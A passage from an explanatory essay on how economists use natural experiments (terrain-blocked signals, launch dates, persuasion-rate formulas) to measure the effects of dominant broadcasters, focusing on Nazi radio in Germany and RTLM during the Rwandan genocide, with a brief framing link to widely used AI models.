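# How Much Dominant Broadcasters Changed Beliefs and Behaviour: Natural Experiments and Their Bearing on AI Models

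## How a broadcaster's reach can serve as an experiment

A dominant broadcaster is a radio or television station, or a network of stations, from which most of a population gets its news or entertainment. To estimate how much such a broadcaster changes what people believe and do, economists and political scientists have studied accidents of geography and timing that gave some towns a signal and left similar towns without one. Their main cases are German radio between 1929 and 1938, the Rwandan station RTLM during the genocide of 1994, Silvio Berlusconi's Mediaset channels in Italy, and West German television in communist East Germany. The same question now applies to AI models that a large share of a population consults.

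Scholars disagreed about how much mass communication persuades people long before they could measure it well. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009), a survey of research on persuasive messages, describes the journalist Walter Lippmann as an early pessimist who in 1922 saw citizens as largely at the mercy of powerful persuaders. In the 1940s and 1950s Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues followed American voters through presidential campaigns and found little sign of such power. After months of campaign messages, most people held their original views more firmly, and very few changed party. The belief that mass communication has "minimal effects" then dominated the field for decades. But the voter surveys could not measure the campaigns' effect, because they could not show what the same people would have thought without the campaign.

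### Why listeners and non-listeners make a poor comparison

Comparing the votes of a station's listeners and non-listeners does not show how much the station changed votes, because people choose stations they already agree with. Suppose 60% of a partisan station's listeners vote for its party, against 30% of everyone else. That gap of 30 percentage points could arise even if the station never changed a vote. A researcher needs the counterfactual, meaning what the listeners would have done without the broadcasts. Non-listeners' votes are not a good estimate of this if the two groups already differed. Adjusting for age, income and schooling helps only partly, because political leaning affects both what people listen to and how they vote.

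Station owners also choose where to put their masts. RTLM (Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines), which called for the extermination of Rwanda's Tutsi minority, had its main transmitter on Mount Muhe in the northwest. That area was the political base of leading figures in Hutu Power, the extremist coalition behind the genocide. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, argues that a simple comparison of covered and uncovered villages probably understates the station's effect, despite the transmitter's location. Coverage was better in the north, but the killing was heavier in the south, because fewer Tutsi lived in the north and the rebel army that ended the genocide advanced from there.

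### Hills, masts and launch dates

In a natural experiment on broadcasting, something outside people's control determines who can receive a broadcast, roughly as a lottery would. Television and FM radio signals travel mostly in straight lines, so a ridge can cut off one village while the next valley gets a clear signal.

Yanagizawa-Drott credits Benjamin Olken with the first use of this kind of strategy to measure media effects. Olken's *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?* (2009) tests whether television weakens village social life, using more than 600 villages in East and Central Java, where mountains interrupt the signal. He compared villages only with others in the same district, an area equivalent to a square about 33 kilometres on a side, to remove broad differences in culture and administration.

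To work out which places a ridge blocks from a signal, researchers borrow software that engineers use to plan coverage. The most common is the Irregular Terrain Model, also known as Longley–Rice. It calculates the signal strength at each point on the ground from a digital relief map and the mast's position, height, power and frequency. For Rwanda, Yanagizawa-Drott ran the model on cells 90 metres square, counted a cell as covered if an ordinary receiver would work there, and calculated the share of each village that could pick up RTLM.

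Raw signal strength still isn't random, because it depends on distance from a transmitter that somebody placed deliberately. Researchers therefore separate the effect of terrain from the effect of placement. In effect, Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages in the same commune (the administrative unit above the village) that were at similar distances from the transmitter and had similar altitude and ruggedness. The remaining differences in coverage depended on whether a hilltop happened to stand between the village and the transmitter. Other researchers calculate the signal each place would get without obstacles, then use only the loss caused by terrain.

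Borders, like hills, can create differences in who receives a broadcast. East Germany's government did not control the West German masts, and their signals faded with distance. *Can Television Reduce Xenophobia?* (Hornuf, Rieger and Hartmann, 2019) compares most of East Germany with its northeastern and southeastern corners, which received no Western television. East Germans mockingly called the southeastern corner, around Dresden, "the valley of the clueless".

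Researchers can also use the timing of a channel's arrival in different places. Before 1993 the government's TVRI was the only television station in Indonesia outside the capital. Private channels then spread unevenly across the country. Olken compared how social participation changed between the early 1990s and 2003 in places that gained many channels and places that gained few, which removes any lasting difference between them. Each additional channel lowered the chance that a person took part in any social organisation over three months by 2.4 percentage points. Researchers have used the arrival of Fox News, the American cable channel, in the same way. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe which towns got it between 1996 and 2000 as largely a matter of chance, after accounting for the towns' other characteristics.

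Researchers then have to check that reception was effectively random. One way is to test whether places with good and bad reception were alike before the broadcasts began. Yanagizawa-Drott found no relation between RTLM coverage and any of the village characteristics he tested, such as population density and distance to the nearest major road. Such tests cannot rule out differences in characteristics that nobody recorded.

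A placebo test looks for an effect where none should exist. If a map of a station's signal predicts votes cast before the station went on air, something other than the station explains the correlation. Yanagizawa-Drott instead repeated his analysis with the coverage of a radio station that did not incite genocide and found no effect on violence, so radio reception alone does not explain the RTLM result. In Germany, the message changed on an existing network, which is close to the ideal check. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, found that the effect of radio on Nazi support changed direction when the political content did.

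### From reception to exposure

All these methods start with reception, which is whether, or how well, a signal reaches a place. Exposure is whether people listen or watch. The two can differ greatly, and an effect of reception can look small because few people tuned in.

Researchers with data on both reception and viewing time can convert an estimate per channel into an estimate per minute. In Java, Olken found that each extra channel a village could receive was associated with about seven more minutes of television a day. It was also associated with seven more minutes of radio, probably because places with good television signals tend to have good radio signals, and with about 4% fewer types of social activity for the typical adult. Spread over those 14 minutes, the decline is roughly 0.3% for each additional daily minute of watching or listening.

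This division is the simplest form of an instrumental variable estimate. An instrumental variable is a factor, here the terrain, that affects the outcome only by changing exposure. If the mountains also kept villagers from attending each other's meetings, this condition would fail, and the ratio would mix the effect of isolation with the effect of television. The estimate also describes only compliers, the economists' term for people who watch when the signal is available and would not watch otherwise.

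Often there are no data on who actually listened or watched. Nobody recorded who listened to RTLM in Rwanda, so Yanagizawa-Drott could estimate only the effect of coverage. On average, 34% of households in the communes he studied owned a radio, so far from everyone in a covered village listened, even allowing for shared sets. In East Germany, by contrast, Hornuf and colleagues report that about 98% of households had a television by 1989, and that 85% of the population regularly used Western radio or television in 1987. The raw effects of coverage in the two countries are therefore not comparable.

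### The persuasion rate

Economists use the persuasion rate to put such results on a common scale. It is the share of those exposed who change their behaviour because of the message, among those who would not otherwise have behaved that way. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in the published version of *Persuasion*, write it as

f = (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

T stands for places with good reception and C for places without it, y is the share of people showing the behaviour, e is the share exposed, and y0 is the share who would show the behaviour with no exposure. The formula assumes that exposure is random and that everyone not already convinced has the same chance f of being won over. The share showing the behaviour in a place with exposure e is then y = y0 + e × f × (1 − y0). Subtracting this equation for C from the same equation for T gives the formula.

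In a hypothetical election, a party wins 44% of the vote where its station's signal is strong and 41% where it is weak. About 60% of people listen to the station in the strong-signal areas, compared with 20% in the weak-signal areas.

1. The vote gap is 3 points and the exposure gap is 40 points, so 3/40 = 0.075. Moving a place from no listeners to all listeners would add 7.5 points to the party's vote.
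2. The 41% already includes some effect of the station, because a fifth of the people there listen. Removing it gives y0 = 41 − 20 × 0.075 = 39.5%.
3. That leaves 60.5% of people to win over, and 0.075/0.605 gives f of about 12%.

The same set of votes thus gives effects of 3 points, 7.5 points and 12%. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. Careless comparisons between studies often mix these measures.

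The gap between the raw effect and the persuasion rate can be much wider than this. DellaVigna and Gentzkow imagine a mailing that raises turnout by one percentage point. If it reached only 10% of voters, and 80% of people would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate is 0.01/(0.1 × 0.2), or 50%.

Their survey also indicates the usual range of persuasion rates. Door-to-door canvassing in New Haven in 1998 had a rate of 15.6% for turnout. Fox News had a rate of 11.6% for the Republican vote, and NTV, an independent Russian station opposed to Vladimir Putin, had a rate of 7.7% for the vote for anti-Putin parties in 1999. Reminder cards sent by post had a rate of 1.0%, but this is a lower bound because the calculation assumes that everybody in the treatment group received the message. DellaVigna and Gentzkow warn that the rate varies with the quality of the message and the audience's prior beliefs.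 It is also an average, so it does not give the effect of one more hour of broadcasting.

A more technical objection matters particularly for the Italian case. Jun and Lee (2023), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, show that the usual formula often overstates the true persuasion rate. The formula takes the change among compliers and rescales it by the share of the whole population left to persuade. If compliers started from a different level of support, as they may have, the result is not the persuasion rate of any actual group.

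Jun and Lee (2025), in *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, use the example of Piedmont, in northwestern Italy, which switched to digital television in stages around the regional elections of 2010. The switch gave viewers an alternative to the analogue channels, which were mostly under Berlusconi's influence. By the time of the vote, digital access was almost complete in the western part of the region and about 40% in the eastern part. Near the line between them, Berlusconi's coalition took 54% of the vote in the east and 5.6 points less in the west. The usual formula converts this difference into a 17% rate of persuading people not to vote for him. Jun and Lee conclude that the data can only place the rate between about 10% and about 49%, and even that range assumes that digital access persuaded nobody to vote for him.

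The same calculation applied to the invented election gives a range of about 5% to about 80%. Most of the precision of the 12% figure came from assuming that exposure was random and everyone was equally persuadable. The range narrows as the exposure gap approaches 100 points, so a rate is more trustworthy when reception greatly affected who watched. The gap was small for Fox News, which few people watched even where cable carried it. The 2018 draft of *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* re-examines that case and finds a fairly large effect on compliers, but also that the data provide hardly any information about the population as a whole.

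### Degrees of dominance

Broadcasters vary in how dominant they are, up to a monopoly with no lawful rival. The four main cases differ in the competition the broadcaster faced and in the accident that lets researchers measure its effect.

| Broadcaster | Position | Source of variation in reception |
|---|---|---|
| German radio | State monopoly under both the Weimar Republic and the Nazis | Some areas had better access to radio than others |
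| RTLM | The more popular of Rwanda's two national stations | Hills between the masts and the villages |
| Mediaset | Dominated private television, beside the public broadcaster RAI | Channels reached different towns at different dates |
| West German television | An outside rival that broke into a state monopoly | Distance from Western masts |

The number of stations is an imperfect guide to how much choice people had. Rwanda had between 30 and 60 independent newspapers at the time of the genocide, according to Yanagizawa-Drott, but few people in the countryside could read them, and for most Rwandans radio was the only source of news. The East German government had an official monopoly on broadcasting but could not enforce it. It tried at first to ban Western programmes, and by the 1970s most of the population was watching them anyway. Each of these studies depends on a gap in coverage,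 because a broadcaster that reached everyone would leave nobody for comparison.

Each case has become the main support for a different view of how broadcasters influence people. The German evidence favours the view that whoever controls the dominant medium can sway a nation towards their side. Those who draw on Rwanda argue that broadcasts mobilise people who are already willing, by telling them what others are doing and what the authorities will allow. The Mediaset case suggests that entertainment shapes people over years, even without an openly political message. The view based on East Germany is that audiences take the amusement or information they want from television, and its politics may have little effect on them.

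## The case that control of radio moves a nation: Germany, 1929 to 1938

Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi minister of propaganda, told the Berlin radio exhibition in August 1933 that without radio the Nazis could not have taken power or used it as they had. An edited version of his diary, published in 1940, covers the weeks after Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933. The party could now call on the state's radio and press, he wrote, and "we shall stage a masterpiece of propaganda".

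In its strongest form, this view holds that control matters more than eloquence. Whoever controls the medium a nation relies on decides which arguments people hear every day and which they never hear. In a close contest, a shift of a few percentage points can decide who governs. The new government can then use the same medium to keep its support and get people to act on its policies. German radio is the best evidence for this view because the political message reversed while the network stayed the same. If radio owners merely differed from other people, their votes should not have changed direction when the message did.

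Historians disagree about Goebbels's claims. Adena and colleagues list William Shirer (1960), who wrote a history of the Third Reich, and Keith Somerville (2012), who wrote about hate radio, among those who think propaganda was as important as Goebbels said. Clemens Zimmermann (2006) argues that Goebbels praised his own propaganda so insistently that later historians took its success for granted, and that the propaganda added little to the other forces that brought the Nazis to power.

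The dates support Zimmermann on one point. The Nazis had hardly ever been on the air when President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor, after negotiations with a former chancellor, Franz von Papen. Eugen Hadamovsky, later Goebbels's deputy and director of broadcasting, wrote in 1933 that Hitler had had to rely on mass rallies because his opponents kept him off the radio. *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects* (Selb and Munzert, 2018) quotes this as a fair description of the years before 1933. Nazi broadcasts therefore cannot explain how Hitler became chancellor, though they may help explain how he won the election five weeks later and kept people's support afterwards.

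### One network, three messages

German radio began in 1923 and 1924, when the state postal company and private investors set up nine regional broadcasters. They offered concerts, plays, lectures, sport and weather. A 1926 regulation banned political content, and the stations carried no campaign material before the May 1928 election.

In 1929 the Nazis and other right-wing parties organised a referendum on repudiating the reparations that Germany owed under the Treaty of Versailles. The government campaigned against the proposal on the radio. In October the interior minister, Carl Severing, told listeners that it concealed crucial facts and undermined the moral foundations of democracy. Political broadcasts multiplied from then on, and almost none included the Nazis or the Communists.

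Adena and colleagues documented the change by counting politicians' appearances on the radio, using catalogues of recordings, radio yearbooks and archives.

| Parliamentary election | Politics on the radio during the campaign | Nazi appearances | Nazi vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1928 | None | 0 | 2.6% |
| September 1930 | All major parties except the Nazis and Communists | 0 | 18.2% |
| July 1932 | Mainly the government, with 16 appearances | 3 | 37.3% |
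| November 1932 | Mainly the government, with 17 appearances | 0 | 33.1% |
| March 1933 | The Nazis and their coalition partner | 28 | 43.9% |

In the presidential election of spring 1932, Hindenburg was the only candidate with any airtime. The Nazis got their three talks that summer, when Papen, then chancellor, was seeking closer ties with them. Later that year the government put the regional companies under the interior ministry and ordered them all to carry a daily "Government Hour". Hitler thus took over a network that his predecessors had centralised. He spoke on it 16 times in the five weeks before the March 1933 election. The DNVP, the Nazis' nationalist coalition partner, made 12 appearances, and no other party got on the air.

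This monopoly covered radio only. Germans could still read opposition newspapers until early 1933, and most homes had no radio. The share of households that owned one rose from a third in 1934 to 65% by 1938, after Goebbels ordered the mass production of cheap receivers and the government excused more people from the licence fee.

### Reception and the Nazi vote

Adena and colleagues calculated the strength of the radio signal at the centre of 958 districts for each of the five elections. They also had the number of radio subscriptions in most districts for April 1931, 1932 and 1933, which averaged 19, 22 and 26 per 100 households. More people subscribed where the signal was stronger.

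Hills caused less of the variation in reception in Germany than in Rwanda or Java. German stations broadcast on AM, which travels much further than the FM and television signals in those studies, and much of northern Germany is flat. Distance from a transmitter therefore explains much of the variation. Engineers had placed the transmitters to reach as many people as possible, so big cities and their suburbs had the best reception. The Nazis did better in the countryside, as Selb and Munzert note, so places with good reception tended to support them less anyway.

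To deal with this, Adena and colleagues compared districts within the same electoral region. They adjusted for population, altitude, distance to the nearest city of more than 50,000 people, religion, occupation, unemployment and votes in 1924. Some of their estimates also follow the same districts from one election to the next.

After these adjustments, each extra decibel of signal reduced the Nazis' gain between May 1928 and September 1930 by 0.061 percentage points and increased their gain between November 1932 and March 1933 by 0.044 points. Signal strength typically differed by 11 to 13 decibels between districts, so these effects amount to about 0.8 points against the Nazis in 1930 and 0.5 points for them in 1933. Other Weimar votes fit the same pattern. Districts with better reception gave less support to the 1929 referendum, and they gave Hindenburg more votes in the first round of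 the 1932 presidential election. Hitler's share in that round was also slightly lower in those districts, but the difference could easily be chance.

Two checks support the method. When Adena and colleagues dropped the flattest districts, the effects rose to between 0.093 and 0.136 points per decibel for 1930 and to 0.050 for 1933. They also ran 120 placebo tests on votes and turnout between 1920 and 1928. Four were significant at the 5% level, fewer than the six or so expected by chance.

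The result for 1933 is more fragile than the result for 1930. In the raw data for 1930, areas with better reception had smaller Nazi gains, and adjusting for other differences weakened this relation but did not remove it. The raw data for March 1933 show no relation. A statistically significant one appears only after adjusting for population, religion and occupation. These adjustments are reasonable, but the finding depends on having chosen the right ones.

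The 1933 campaign also took place under growing terror. After the Reichstag fire in late February, the government suspended most civil liberties and arrested Communist leaders. It also suppressed Communist and socialist newspapers, and Nazis attacked Social Democratic meetings. If repression was heavier in and around the cities, where radio reception was better, it could explain why the Nazis gained more in areas with better reception. Adena and colleagues' estimates hardly changed when they adjusted for the number of newspapers, cinemas and Hitler speeches in each district, but they did not adjust for local arrests or violence against the left.

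The Nazis may also have been catching up in places where they had been weak. Between November 1932 and March 1933 their average district vote share rose from 35% to 47% while the differences between districts shrank, so the party must have tended to gain more where it had previously done worse. If hostile broadcasts had held the Nazis back in districts with good reception, the party had more room to gain there once those broadcasts stopped. Some of the 1933 effect may therefore come from silencing the Nazis' opponents rather than from what Hitler said on the air.

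### How much radio changed the national result

Adena and colleagues estimate that without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3% of the vote in September 1930 instead of 18.2%, which would have brought them close to the largest party, the Social Democrats, who won 24.5%. They also estimate that if radio broadcasts had stopped in January 1933, the Nazis would have won 41.0% that March instead of 43.9%. That 2.9-point difference is about a quarter of the Nazis' gain since November 1932. The Nazis and the DNVP together won just under 52%, so their coalition would have lost its majority if those 2.9 points had gone to the opposition.

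These estimates require a long extrapolation, since no part of Germany was without radio. Even the district with the fewest subscriptions in 1931 had more than four per 100 households. Adena and colleagues convert signal strength into a predicted subscription rate. In 1930 each additional predicted subscription per 100 households reduced the Nazi vote by 0.217 points, and the average prediction was 18.8. Multiplying the two gives the estimate of 4.1 points. But the lowest prediction for any district was 15 in 1930 and 20 in 1933. The estimated difference between the districts with the best and worst reception was 3.6 points in 1930 and 1.8 points in 1933. Extrapolating to a Germany without radio means assuming that each subscription has the same effect all the way down to zero.

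Even an effect of 4.1 points is small compared with the Nazis' rise from 2.6% of the vote in May 1928 to 37.3% in July 1932. For most of that time, radio carried almost no Nazi speakers and increasing argument against them. Meanwhile, the Depression was driving voters to extreme parties. A broadcasting monopoly opposed to the Nazis may have slowed them, but it did not stop them from becoming the largest party.

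### From subscriptions to persuaded listeners

Signal strength is only a proxy for listening. Comparing districts by their number of subscriptions is more direct, but gives much smaller effects. In 1930, one more subscription per 100 households was associated with a Nazi gain 0.086 points smaller. When Adena and colleagues used signal strength as an instrumental variable for subscriptions, the reduction was 0.347 points, about four times as large. For 1933, the simple estimate is 0.031 points in the Nazis' favour and the instrumented estimate is 0.218, about seven times as large but significant only at the 10% level.

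One likely reason is that subscriptions are a poor count of listeners. Some people evaded the fee, and many listened in groups. Around 1930 there were some 2,000 "listening communities", mostly in villages, where teachers or priests gathered people around a set. Random errors in measuring exposure push a simple estimate towards zero, so they could explain why it is too small in both years. Differences in who bought radios are a less natural explanation. If the only problem were that subscribers were less friendly to the Nazis than their neighbours, the simple estimate for 1930 would exaggerate the effect of radio, but it appears to understate it.

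The instrumented estimates can also be too large, because they include other influences in the effect of additional subscriptions. A stronger signal gives existing subscribers clearer reception, and it may bring more neighbours round to listen. Places near a transmitter may also differ politically from places far away in unmeasured ways.

The estimated loss of 0.347 points is larger than listening within subscribers' own households could produce. One more subscribing household in 100 exposes about 1% of voters to radio at home. Only about a fifth of those voters would otherwise have voted for the Nazis, so the party could lose at most about 0.2 points. Either many people from other households listened to each set, or something besides radio contributed to the estimate.

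Adena and colleagues also express their results as persuasion rates. Assuming each subscription reached four voters, they report a rate of 36.8% for the 1930 message, which was to reject the extremist parties, and 9.8% for the 1933 message, which was to vote Nazi. The rates rise to 73.6% and 19.6% if each subscription reached two voters, and fall to 21.0% and 5.6% if each reached seven.

Most of the gap between the two rates comes from how many people were left to persuade. In 1930 the government's message could win over only those who would otherwise have voted Nazi, about 19% of voters. In 1933 the Nazis could win over anyone who would otherwise have stayed at home or voted for another party, about 62% of the electorate. Under the four-voter assumption, about 7% of listeners changed their vote in 1930 and about 6% did in 1933. Dividing those figures by 0.19 and 0.62 respectively gives the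 high rate for 1930 and the low rate for 1933. The Nazi broadcasts moved almost as large a share of their listeners as the government's had. They did so in five weeks, with a campaign aimed mainly at uneducated workers, few of whom owned a radio.

Both rates appear to be too low because of a calculation error. Adena and colleagues multiply subscriptions per household by four to get listening voters per household, but the persuasion rate depends on the share of voters who listened. German households had about 2.5 voters each, so they should also divide by 2.5, which raises the rates to about 92% for 1930 and 25% for 1933. The published figures would be correct if each subscription reached ten voters rather than four.

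A rate of 92% is hard to believe, because it would mean that fairly mild pro-government programmes dissuaded nearly every listener who was going to vote Nazi. It's more likely that each radio set reached many more than four voters, or that the Nazis had some other disadvantage in 1930 in areas with good reception. The direction of the German results is therefore more trustworthy than their size.

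### Hitler's speeches as a comparison

If Nazi persuasion was as powerful as Goebbels claimed, Hitler's speaking tours should have had a visible effect too. Selb and Munzert counted 455 public appearances by Hitler between March 1927 and March 1933, with a total attendance of at least 4.5 million. They consider this a case where strong campaign effects were most likely to appear, because Hitler campaigned far more than any rival, with loudspeakers and, from April 1932, a chartered aeroplane. Of the four earlier studies of Nazi campaign events they describe, two found that the party gained more where it had been active and two found no effect.

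Hitler did not choose his venues at random, so visited and unvisited places are not directly comparable. For each election, Selb and Munzert estimated how likely he was to visit each of about 1,000 counties, based on the size of the electorate, the closeness of the contest for seats, the strength of the local party, the previous Nazi vote, the distance to an airfield, and earlier visits by Hitler and speeches by Goebbels. They then paired each visited county with an unvisited one with almost the same estimated chance of a visit, and compared the change in the Nazi vote since the previous election. They excluded counties next to a visited area from the comparison group because people there might have travelled to hear him.

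Hitler's visits made a negligible difference in the parliamentary elections. Selb and Munzert found a positive effect only in the presidential runoff of April 1932, which followed an unusually short, intense and one-sided campaign. The estimate for the runoff depends on 21 appearances, all in counties where Hitler had spoken before. Only Hindenburg had access to the radio at the time.

Hitler's rallies probably drew people who were already sympathetic, while radio brought politics to people who had bought a set for the music. Newspapers also reported his speeches across the country, and a comparison between counties cannot detect an influence that reached all of them. Selb and Munzert's result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that Hitler's oratory was the main cause of the Nazis' rise. It also makes small effects of radio, like those Adena and colleagues found between districts, more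 plausible than very large ones.

### Radio under the dictatorship

After the March election Goebbels told radio producers to indoctrinate the party's supporters so thoroughly that "no one can break away any more". Elections soon stopped being a measure of support, so Adena and colleagues studied other kinds of behaviour.

Across 613 districts, radio reception had no clear relation to the number of people who joined the Nazi party in the year before Hitler took office. From February to May 1933, after the programming changed, each extra decibel of signal strength went with about 0.5% more new members, or roughly 6% for a typical difference in reception. Some of those people may have joined to protect their careers once the party was in power, and radio could have encouraged that without changing their convictions.

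To study attitudes to Jews, Adena and colleagues used records from more than 1,300 cities. Between 1929 and 1932, discrimination and violence against Jews were slightly less common where radio reception was better, but the difference was not statistically significant. In 1933 and 1934, they were more common where reception was better, although antisemitic broadcasts were still relatively rare. These broadcasts became prominent in September 1935, when the regime announced its new racial laws, and were a constant theme from the beginning of 1939.

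For the later period they had three measures:

- the number of Jews deported before 1942, mostly after denunciations by ordinary Germans
- readers' letters between 1935 and 1938 to *Der Stürmer*, an antisemitic Nazi newspaper
- attacks on synagogues during the pogrom of November 1938

A signal ten decibels stronger was associated with about a fifth more deportations and about a fifth more letters, but had no clear relation to attacks on synagogues. The party organised those attacks nationally, so local opinion may have mattered less.

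### Where propaganda backfired

These are averages, and the effects differed greatly between cities. Adena and colleagues expected propaganda to work better where people already had some sympathy for it, so they looked for old signs of antisemitism. One was whether a city's inhabitants had attacked its Jewish community during the Black Death of 1348 to 1350. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth had earlier linked those pogroms to antisemitic violence under the Nazis.

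About 300 of the cities had a Jewish community at the time of the Black Death. In those that had a pogrom then, each extra decibel of radio signal in the 1930s was associated with about 1.4% more deportations and 1.7% more letters. Nazi radio appears to have backfired in the more tolerant cities that had no pogrom, where each extra decibel was associated with about 3.5% fewer deportations and 6.5% fewer letters.

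The effect of radio on deportations and letters varied in a similar but less dramatic way with the 1924 vote for the NSFP, an extreme nationalist party. The effect was larger where the NSFP had done well, and there was no clear effect in either direction where it had won almost no votes. Adena and colleagues also used inequality in landownership as a sign of popular discontent. Radio had stronger effects in more unequal areas, but it did not significantly reduce deportations or letters in the most equal ones.

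The evidence is good that predisposition mattered, but weaker that there was a backfire. The backfire in deportations and letters depends on comparing cities with and without medieval pogroms, and on the minority of those 300 cities that had none, probably around a hundred. The fall in deportations is significant only at the 10% level. The fall in letters is much clearer statistically, but the average city produced fewer than two letters, while one produced 354.

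Adena and colleagues conclude from the backfire that at least part of the broadcasts' effect came from listeners changing their minds, some of them against the regime. Broadcasts can also produce coordination, by showing people who already hate Jews that the authorities will not punish them for acting on it. Coordination might have no effect on people who don't share that hatred, but it should not make them denounce fewer Jews, and denunciations appear to have fallen in tolerant cities.

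News about what the authorities will do can reduce denunciations without changing anybody's opinions, which weakens this argument. Someone who already disapproved of the persecution might learn from the radio how serious the danger was, and then warn or hide a Jewish neighbour. Jews could hear the broadcasts too, and if those with better reception left earlier, fewer remained for their neighbours to denounce. These responses would have to be more common in tolerant cities to explain the results, which is possible if neighbours there were readier to help. They explain the fall in letters to *Der Stürmer* less convincingly, because a letter needed only a willing writer. The letters are therefore better evidence than the denunciations that propaganda put some listeners off.

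The argument also applies only to the tolerant cities. In cities with a history of antisemitism, where the broadcasts worked as the Nazis intended, persuasion and coordination would both have led to more denunciations and more letters. Listeners may have come to hate Jews more, or they may just have learned that the regime would welcome a denunciation. Adena and colleagues measured behaviour but not beliefs, so their results fit either explanation.

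## The case that broadcasts mobilise people already willing: RTLM in Rwanda

A radio station can help cause violence without changing anyone's convictions, by signalling to people already prepared to attack their neighbours that it is time to begin. On this view, broadcasts work mainly through a minority who were already close to acting, and the audience's predisposition matters more than how persuasive the message is. The main example is the Rwandan station RTLM, which is also the standard example for the much stronger claim that radio turned ordinary people into killers.

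### The station and its reputation

In 1991 about a tenth of Rwandans were Tutsi. Most of the rest were Hutu, who had dominated the government since independence in 1962. The Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel army of mainly Tutsi refugees, invaded from Uganda in October 1990 and signed a peace agreement with the government in August 1993. On 6 April 1994 attackers shot down the plane carrying the Hutu president, Juvénal Habyarimana. Within days Hutu extremists took over the government, and soldiers, militias and civilians were soon killing Tutsi across the country. They had killed at least 500,000 by the time the RPF defeated the government's forces in July.

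Members of Hutu Power had launched RTLM in July 1993, with President Habyarimana's support. It broadcast popular music, phone-ins and gossip, and quickly became the country's favourite station. According to Yanagizawa-Drott, on the morning after Habyarimana's death the state station, Radio Rwanda, played only classical music while RTLM gave the news. Power struggles kept Radio Rwanda largely inactive for the first weeks of the genocide, and RTLM became the voice of the new government. Its presenters described Tutsi in dehumanising terms and portrayed killing them as self-defence. They also made clear that the government would not punish the killers, and sometimes broadcast the names and whereabouts of people, whom militias then attacked.

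Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN peacekeepers in Rwanda, later wrote that radio there was "akin to the voice of God". During the genocide, he had asked other countries to jam RTLM. The US Defense Department estimated that jamming would cost about $4 million, and American officials decided against it. In 2003 the UN's criminal tribunal for Rwanda convicted the station's founders, and its judgment helped spread the nickname "radio machete".

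Some academic accounts made equally strong claims. *Radio in the Rwandan Genocide*, by Christine Kellow and Leslie Steeves, describes media effects "on a massive scale", which the two scholars attributed partly to a Rwandan habit of obeying officials. Li (2004), in *Echoes of violence*, points out that RTLM was younger than both Radio Rwanda and the RPF's own station, so a habit of obeying the radio cannot explain why people followed RTLM. Many of the Rwandans he interviewed in 2000 remembered comparing the stations, arguing about them and doubting what they heard, including on RTLM.

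### Straus's evidence against "radio machete"

The political scientist Scott Straus made the fullest case for a more limited effect in *What Is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007), which he condensed in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*. He asked whether RTLM's broadcasts explain where and when the genocide began and why ordinary people joined in.

Straus started with the station's reach. The killing was national, but a radio technician told the tribunal that RTLM had only two transmitters, which covered the capital, Kigali, some areas to its south and east, and part of the west. Straus had no exact coverage map, so he compared four possible ones with the dates when violence began in about two-thirds of Rwanda's 145 communes. If RTLM had covered the whole country, violence should have begun everywhere at once, but in some regions it took two weeks or more. If the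 station reached only Kigali and its surroundings, its area included communes where the killing began early, late and in between. The map based on the technician's evidence matched the dates better, covering mainly places where violence began early, but violence also began early in many places outside it.

The last map assumed that low, flat areas had the best reception. It matched the timing of the violence poorly, because violence began earliest in some of the highest and most mountainous prefectures. But the assumption was doubtful, since one of RTLM's masts stood on a mountain in the northwest. Together, the maps are good evidence that the genocide could begin without RTLM, but weaker evidence on whether RTLM made it begin sooner where people could hear it.

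Straus then compared the dates of the broadcasts with the dates of the killings. Most of the killing took place between 6 April and early May, but the most virulent broadcasts in the tribunal's collection came from mid-May onwards, as the government was losing the war. The judgment lists about ten cases in which killers attacked people or places that RTLM had named, nearly all in or near Kigali. Straus argues that even if the true number were 20 times as large, those attacks would be a small part of a genocide that killed at least half a million people.

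The argument about content rests on limited evidence. Straus had 34 transcripts covering about 35 hours of airtime, and only four were definitely from the month when most of the killing took place. He acknowledges that more extreme broadcasts from those weeks may have been lost or never recorded. More material has since become available, and *African Media Portrayals of the 1994 Genocide Against the Tutsi* draws on 21 transcripts from the first month alone. Straus also measured how inflammatory a broadcast was by counting explicit terms in translation. This method would miss euphemisms, such as everyday words for work, which Li shows RTLM often used. Richards, Baele and Coan (2019), in *Studying "Radio Machete"*, list dependence on translations and inconsistent sampling among the common weaknesses of research on these broadcasts.

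Straus's best evidence came from his 2002 survey of 210 perpetrators who had confessed and been sentenced, selected at random in 15 prisons. Asked directly whether the radio had led them to take part, about 85% of the 176 who answered said no. Nobody named radio as the main reason for joining in or as the main cause of the genocide. Most said somebody had recruited them in person, usually an official, a prominent local figure or a group of violent men. Small groups of local leaders and young toughs went from house to house, or to markets and bars, and collected other men for attacks and roadblocks. The reasons people gave for going along included fear of other Hutu, obedience, fear of the rebels, revenge and the chance to loot.

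The roughly 15% who said radio had influenced them tended to have committed more violence than the rest and were more likely to have led attacks. Straus does not claim that radio caused this, and people who already hated Tutsi may have chosen RTLM because they agreed with it. He concludes that radio had a "marginal but real" impact. It stirred a small number of committed people to act, helped hardliners in different places coordinate, and showed everyone else who was in charge.

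Convicted killers are not always reliable witnesses, but it is notable that so few blamed the radio, which would have been a convenient excuse. The sample is a more serious problem, because studies of perpetrators often miss the people *Some left to tell the tale* calls "murderers in the middle", who took orders from above, recruited others and killed with enthusiasm. If RTLM mainly influenced such people, a survey of prisoners would underestimate its effect. Their recruits would also say, truthfully, that a neighbour had brought them in, even if that neighbour was acting on what he had heard on the radio.

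### What hills and court records add

Yanagizawa-Drott compared nearby villages whose radio reception differed because of hills, so his results do not depend on anyone's account of their own motives. He counted how many people took part in each village using records from the gacaca, community courts that Rwanda set up from 2001 to deal with hundreds of thousands of suspects. The courts prosecuted about 77,000 people for planning, leading or organising violence, which he calls militia violence, and about 433,000 for violence outside organised groups, which he calls individual violence. The militia label is approximate because that category also included people accused of rape.

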